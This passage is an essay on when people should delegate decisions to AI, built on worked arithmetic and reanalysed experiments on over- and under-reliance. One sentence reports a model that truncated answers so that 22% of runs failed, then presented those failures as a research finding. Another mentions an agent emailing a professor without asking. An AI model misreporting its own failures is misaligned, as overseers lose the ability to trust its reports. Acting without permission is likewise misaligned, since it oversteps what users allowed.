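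Guo and colleagues' method also distinguishes following an AI too often or too seldom overall from following it about as often as one should but in the wrong cases. They reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people answered questions from a law school admission test with an AI's help. The participants followed the AI somewhat too often, but this hurt their performance only a little. Most of their loss came from following it in the wrong cases, so a general warning to trust the AI less would hardly have helped.

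### A standard for delegation

These measures all depend on the person seeing the AI's answer before she decides. A traveller who delegates a booking sees the answer only afterwards, if at all, so she can't be expected to reject a bad one. It is fair to judge a decision about delegating only by what the person could have known beforehand.

Suppose a person is right in 75 of 100 cases and an AI in 85. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong in about 4 of 100 cases (25% × 15%). The rest divide up as follows.

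| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 64 | 11 |
| Person wrong | 21 | 4 |

If she never delegates, she gets 75 right, and if she always delegates, she gets 85. If she knew whom to trust in each case, she would get about 96, missing only the four that she and the AI both get wrong. Compared with that ideal, she gets 21 fewer right by always refusing and 11 fewer by always delegating.

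The figure of 96 assumes that the person's and the AI's errors are independent. A perfect choice between them would give 100 if they never failed in the same case, but 85 if the person also failed in every case where the AI did. In practice the figure will often be below 96, because a blurred photograph or a badly worded question can cause both to fail.

The bigger difficulty is telling the cases apart. A person who has no idea how to do so should delegate everything, because dividing the cases at random would give her only 80. Seeing the AI's answers first might not help. If she switched and stayed at the same rates as the people in the hotel-review experiment who saw only the AI's answer, she would get about 78, seven fewer than if she had never looked. Guo and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier hotel-review experiment by Lai and Tan, and found that following the AI every time would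 have beaten the participants' actual performance in every version they examined.

She can do better if she can sort the cases in advance. Suppose 60 of the 100 are ordinary and 40 are unusual. The AI gets 57 of the ordinary cases and 28 of the unusual ones right, while she gets 43 and 32. If she delegates the ordinary cases and keeps the unusual ones, the total is 57 + 32 = 89. She can't reach the other seven of the possible 96 without information she lacks when she delegates. By this standard, she is right to refuse to delegate the 40 unusual cases and wrong to refuse the other 60, assuming all errors are equally serious. If they aren't, she should compare expected losses instead.

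### How well people choose

In a bargaining experiment, people preferred an AI that advised them to one that acted for them, although the second benefited their groups more. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) had 243 people trade coloured chips in groups of three. Each colour was worth a different amount to each player, so a trade could leave both sides better off, but players knew only their own values. On each turn, one player proposed an exchange and the other two privately accepted or declined.

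In one experiment, participants played three trading games, each with a different kind of help from the same AI model. An "Advisor" suggested a move, a "Coach" commented on the player's own idea, and a "Delegate" made the move for the player. Players could also ignore the help and act alone. Afterwards, 44% preferred the game with the Advisor and 19% preferred the one with the Delegate. Yet only access to the Delegate significantly increased what the groups gained from trading.

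Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to what they call a human filter. The AI's proposals created more value than people's own in all three games, but players with the Advisor and the Coach changed or ignored many of the suggestions and went back to the cautious trades people make without AI. The Delegate's proposals were submitted unedited.

The players were not necessarily wrong to prefer the Advisor. Much of the Delegate's benefit went to other people, since players who had no help themselves gained 21.6% more when others used it. There is only suggestive evidence that delegating also raised the delegator's own earnings, so a player who cared about those earnings and liked being in charge may have had little reason to switch. The game also suited the AI, which was known to trade better than people. A user booking a hotel rarely knows that the AI will do better than they would.

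Choosing well also requires accurate beliefs about the AI, and people seem to revise theirs too slowly. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* reports the experiment with grammar, travel and image questions, in which 240 people made 7,200 decisions about whether to accept an AI's output or act independently. The researchers scripted the outputs so that the AI's accuracy was fixed within each task but differed between tasks.

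As people watched the AI succeed or fail, they revised their beliefs about its accuracy in the right direction, but only about half as far as they would have under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence. Suppose a woman who is right 70% of the time expects an AI to be right 60% of the time, and holds that belief as firmly as if she had already watched it handle ten cases. She then sees it get nine out of ten right. Under Bayes' rule, her new estimate should be (6 + 9) ÷ 20, or 75%, but if she moves only half as far, she ends up at 67.5% and refuses an AI that she should now accept. The same slowness would keep her delegating for too long to an AI that had started to fail.

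People also carried beliefs from one task to the next. If someone's estimate of the AI's accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task, her first estimate in the next was 3 to 4 points higher. A traveller who has seen an agent make mistakes when correcting her grammar may start out too doubtful about its flight bookings. The researchers argue that a rational user would start afresh with each task. That seems too strict for real products, because a system's performance on one task is often evidence, though weak, of how well its developer built the rest. A few results from the new task should outweigh it.

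People would make different choices even if their beliefs about today's AI were accurate. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six recent models for the research group Epoch AI on tasks that its own staff do. None of the models, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in an earlier round, in October 2026, the two best models met 65% of the requirements on average. They did better on clearly defined work, such as coding, than on work that needs judgment. In one experiment, a model limited the length of answers so tightly that 22% of runs produced none, then presented those failures as a finding about the models it was testing. Hong and colleagues count a score of 65% as a failed task, because someone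 still has to find and fix each mistake.

Epoch is therefore right not to hand these jobs over completely. But it dropped a basic chart-making task from its test set because one of the models could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and it now partly automates that step. Epoch also judges the models against a skilled employee. A shopkeeper who has never designed a graphic might get a better one from a model that fails Epoch's test than she could make herself, so the same result can justify a professional's refusal but not hers.

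Knowing when to refuse may also be getting harder as AI improves. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, writes that the best models still fall well behind people in parts of many tasks, but that these gaps are no longer simple errors and are harder to describe. Users could once learn to watch for invented references or bad arithmetic, but they may need to be experts to notice a weakness such as poor judgment about which findings matter.

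### Is a refusal that costs money a mistake?

Suppose each right answer in the earlier example is worth $1. If the person can't tell which cases to delegate, she can expect $85 if she always delegates and $75 if she always decides herself. Whether her refusal is a mistake depends partly on whether she values deciding for herself.

Much of the research on reliance judges it only by results. Schemmer and colleagues define appropriate reliance by performance, although they add in a footnote that it could also be judged ethically, because humans have a duty of oversight when the stakes are high. On a strict reading, a person who gives up $10 by refusing to delegate has under-relied on the AI, whatever her reason. This view has the advantages that anyone can check it and that people can't excuse every bad choice by saying afterwards that they enjoyed making it.

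The opposing view holds that the value of a decision depends partly on making it oneself. In *Human Trust in AI*, a survey of economic experiments, Irlenbusch (2026) defines under-reliance as rejecting a useful AI despite credible evidence that it performs well. But he warns against treating all resistance as irrational, since some of it is based on principles such as agency and dignity. He also argues that researchers should consider people's own values when judging whether reliance is warranted.

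Guo and colleagues judge decisions by a payoff, and their mathematics allows that payoff to include a value for control. Keeping all 100 decisions costs this person $10, or about 12% of what the AI would earn her. In the lottery experiments that measured the control premium, people would pay about 5% on average to choose for themselves, while those who liked choosing would pay 14%. Someone who values control an average amount should therefore delegate even if the payoff includes control, but someone who especially likes choosing could reasonably refuse.

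This defence works only if she knows what refusing costs. If she wrongly believes that she is right in 90 of the 100 cases, she thinks she gains $5 by keeping them, so her refusal rests on a false belief rather than a taste for control. To find out, we can show her both records and ask again. If she still wants to decide, we have no good reason to call her refusal an error. If she changes her mind, her first refusal was a mistake by her own standards.

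Some people would refuse to delegate certain decisions to AI whatever the benefit. A man who believes that no machine should choose which patient receives a donated kidney may be wrong about ethics, but his objection doesn't depend on enjoying the choice or misjudging the AI's accuracy, so weighing the benefits and harms can't refute it. Both his principle and the desire for control become harder to defend when refusing harms someone else. A doctor who rejects a more accurate diagnosis because she likes to make her own gets the satisfaction, while her patient bears the risk. The players in the bargaining game who preferred to make their own offers also cost their partners money, though the partners never learned of it.

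### Remedies for doubt about accuracy

Refusing isn't a problem to fix when someone clearly prefers to make the decision herself, but someone who doubts that the AI has learned from enough data needs evidence that it gets cases like hers right.

Such evidence can improve people's choices as well as their opinion of the AI. In the hotel-review experiment by Lai and Tan, participants who saw how accurate the AI was did better than those who saw a heatmap of the words that had influenced it. According to the reanalysis by Guo and colleagues, the two groups lost about the same amount by following the AI too often or too rarely, but those who saw its accuracy were better at choosing when to follow it. In the simulated market described earlier, people also delegated more when they could see that a system's data were good. The danger is that a good score on one task will make people trust the AI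 with another that nobody has tested, as the carry-over of beliefs suggests.

Developers often offer explanations instead, and these carry a greater risk. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports that explanations containing examples reduced under-reliance, in that people were more likely to switch to the AI's right answers than with explanations that only highlighted features of the case. But the examples also increased over-reliance, in that people were less likely to keep their own right answers than with no explanation.

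*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that written explanations raised appropriate reliance slightly, by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the explanations' effect on how often people followed the AI did not differ detectably between right and wrong advice, so there was no sign that they helped people tell the two apart. If an AI is usually right, anything that persuades people to follow it more will improve their average score, even an explanation that is merely fluent. The same explanation would lower their score on a task where the AI is usually wrong.

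*Adjust for Trust* (2025) proposes offering explanations more selectively, when a user's trust is low, in the hope that a doubtful reader will examine them more critically. A user can also ask for the evidence behind a recommendation. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who used the underlying evidence in their decisions reported relying on the AI less, while those who used its explanations reported relying on it more. This is only a correlation, and sceptical people may be more likely to look for evidence. But a traveller who reads a hotel's recent reviews can at least discover that the AI was wrong to recommend it, which she can hardly do by reading the AI's explanation.

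### Remedies for the wish for control

People who want control may accept an agent if they can veto or adjust its decisions, as the forecasting experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues suggest. But in the bargaining experiment, players who could edit the AI's offers often made them worse. Zhu and colleagues propose a veto window, in which the agent's decision takes effect unless the user stops it within a set time. The user stays in charge but has to act only when she sees a problem.

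Whether a veto improves results depends on how well the person uses it. In the example with 100 cases, the AI is wrong and the person right in about 11. If she vetoes the AI in 40% of those, she gains between four and five right answers. In about 21 other cases, the AI is right and she would have been wrong. If she overrules it in more than about a fifth of those, she loses more right answers than she gained.

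The user may also veto too rarely. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, people corrected the AI's wrong advice only about 40% of the time, with or without explanations. A veto she never uses makes her feel in control but leaves her exposed to nearly all the agent's mistakes. It could even be worse than open delegation if the developer takes fewer precautions because a person is supposed to be checking.

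Some designs make people check the AI's answers more carefully. Raees and Papangelis list cognitive forcing among the methods that improved reliance. It makes people think before they can accept the AI's answer, for example by having them write down their own first. Second opinions also helped, but showing how uncertain the AI was had no clear effect. Careful checking takes time, though, and a traveller who plans every trip herself before looking at the agent's plan saves no time. It makes more sense to reserve this effort for unusual or expensive decisions.

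### Remedies for high stakes and missing accountability

A person who fears a serious mistake may agree to delegate if the harm the agent can do is limited. The agent might have a spending cap, a rule against non-refundable bookings, or no permission to send messages without approval. Such limits reduce the expected harm, but the evidence that they make people more willing to delegate is indirect. The students who objected when an agent emailed a professor without asking were all still willing to use it, and most wanted better previews.

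Limits may also make people careless. According to Raees and Papangelis, people are less likely to over-rely on an AI when a correct answer matters a lot to them, such as when they want to avoid sending a boss an unprofessional email. When less is at stake, they have less reason to check the answer. A traveller with a $50 cap on each booking might stop reading the confirmations, and the agent could still waste $2,000 over 40 bookings a year. Adding a yearly cap or checking a few bookings at random would prevent this.

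When people refuse because nobody would answer for a mistake, the remedy is to name someone who will, and to give that person the power to correct the AI as well as the duty to apologize for it. Irlenbusch recommends that authority, expertise and responsibility go together. According to his survey, when they don't, people may use the AI to shift blame, reject good advice to protect themselves, or conform to the AI too readily. A hospital that holds a doctor responsible for an AI's diagnoses but gives the doctor no time to review them does not make its patients safer.

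This remedy may also make the person who delegates less careful. In the experiment by Bartling and Fischbacher, people who passed an unfair decision to someone else escaped most of the punishment for it. A manager who knows that the software company will answer for a bad hiring decision may examine the AI's choice less closely than she would her own. She should therefore remain answerable for choosing to delegate, even if the company answers for how its system works.

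Making a named person at the company accountable doesn't help someone who wants to answer for the outcome herself. The traveller who wants her father to complain to her about the hotel would lose that responsibility if he complained to the agent's developer instead. She could let the agent shortlist three hotels, then choose one herself and tell her father she chose it.
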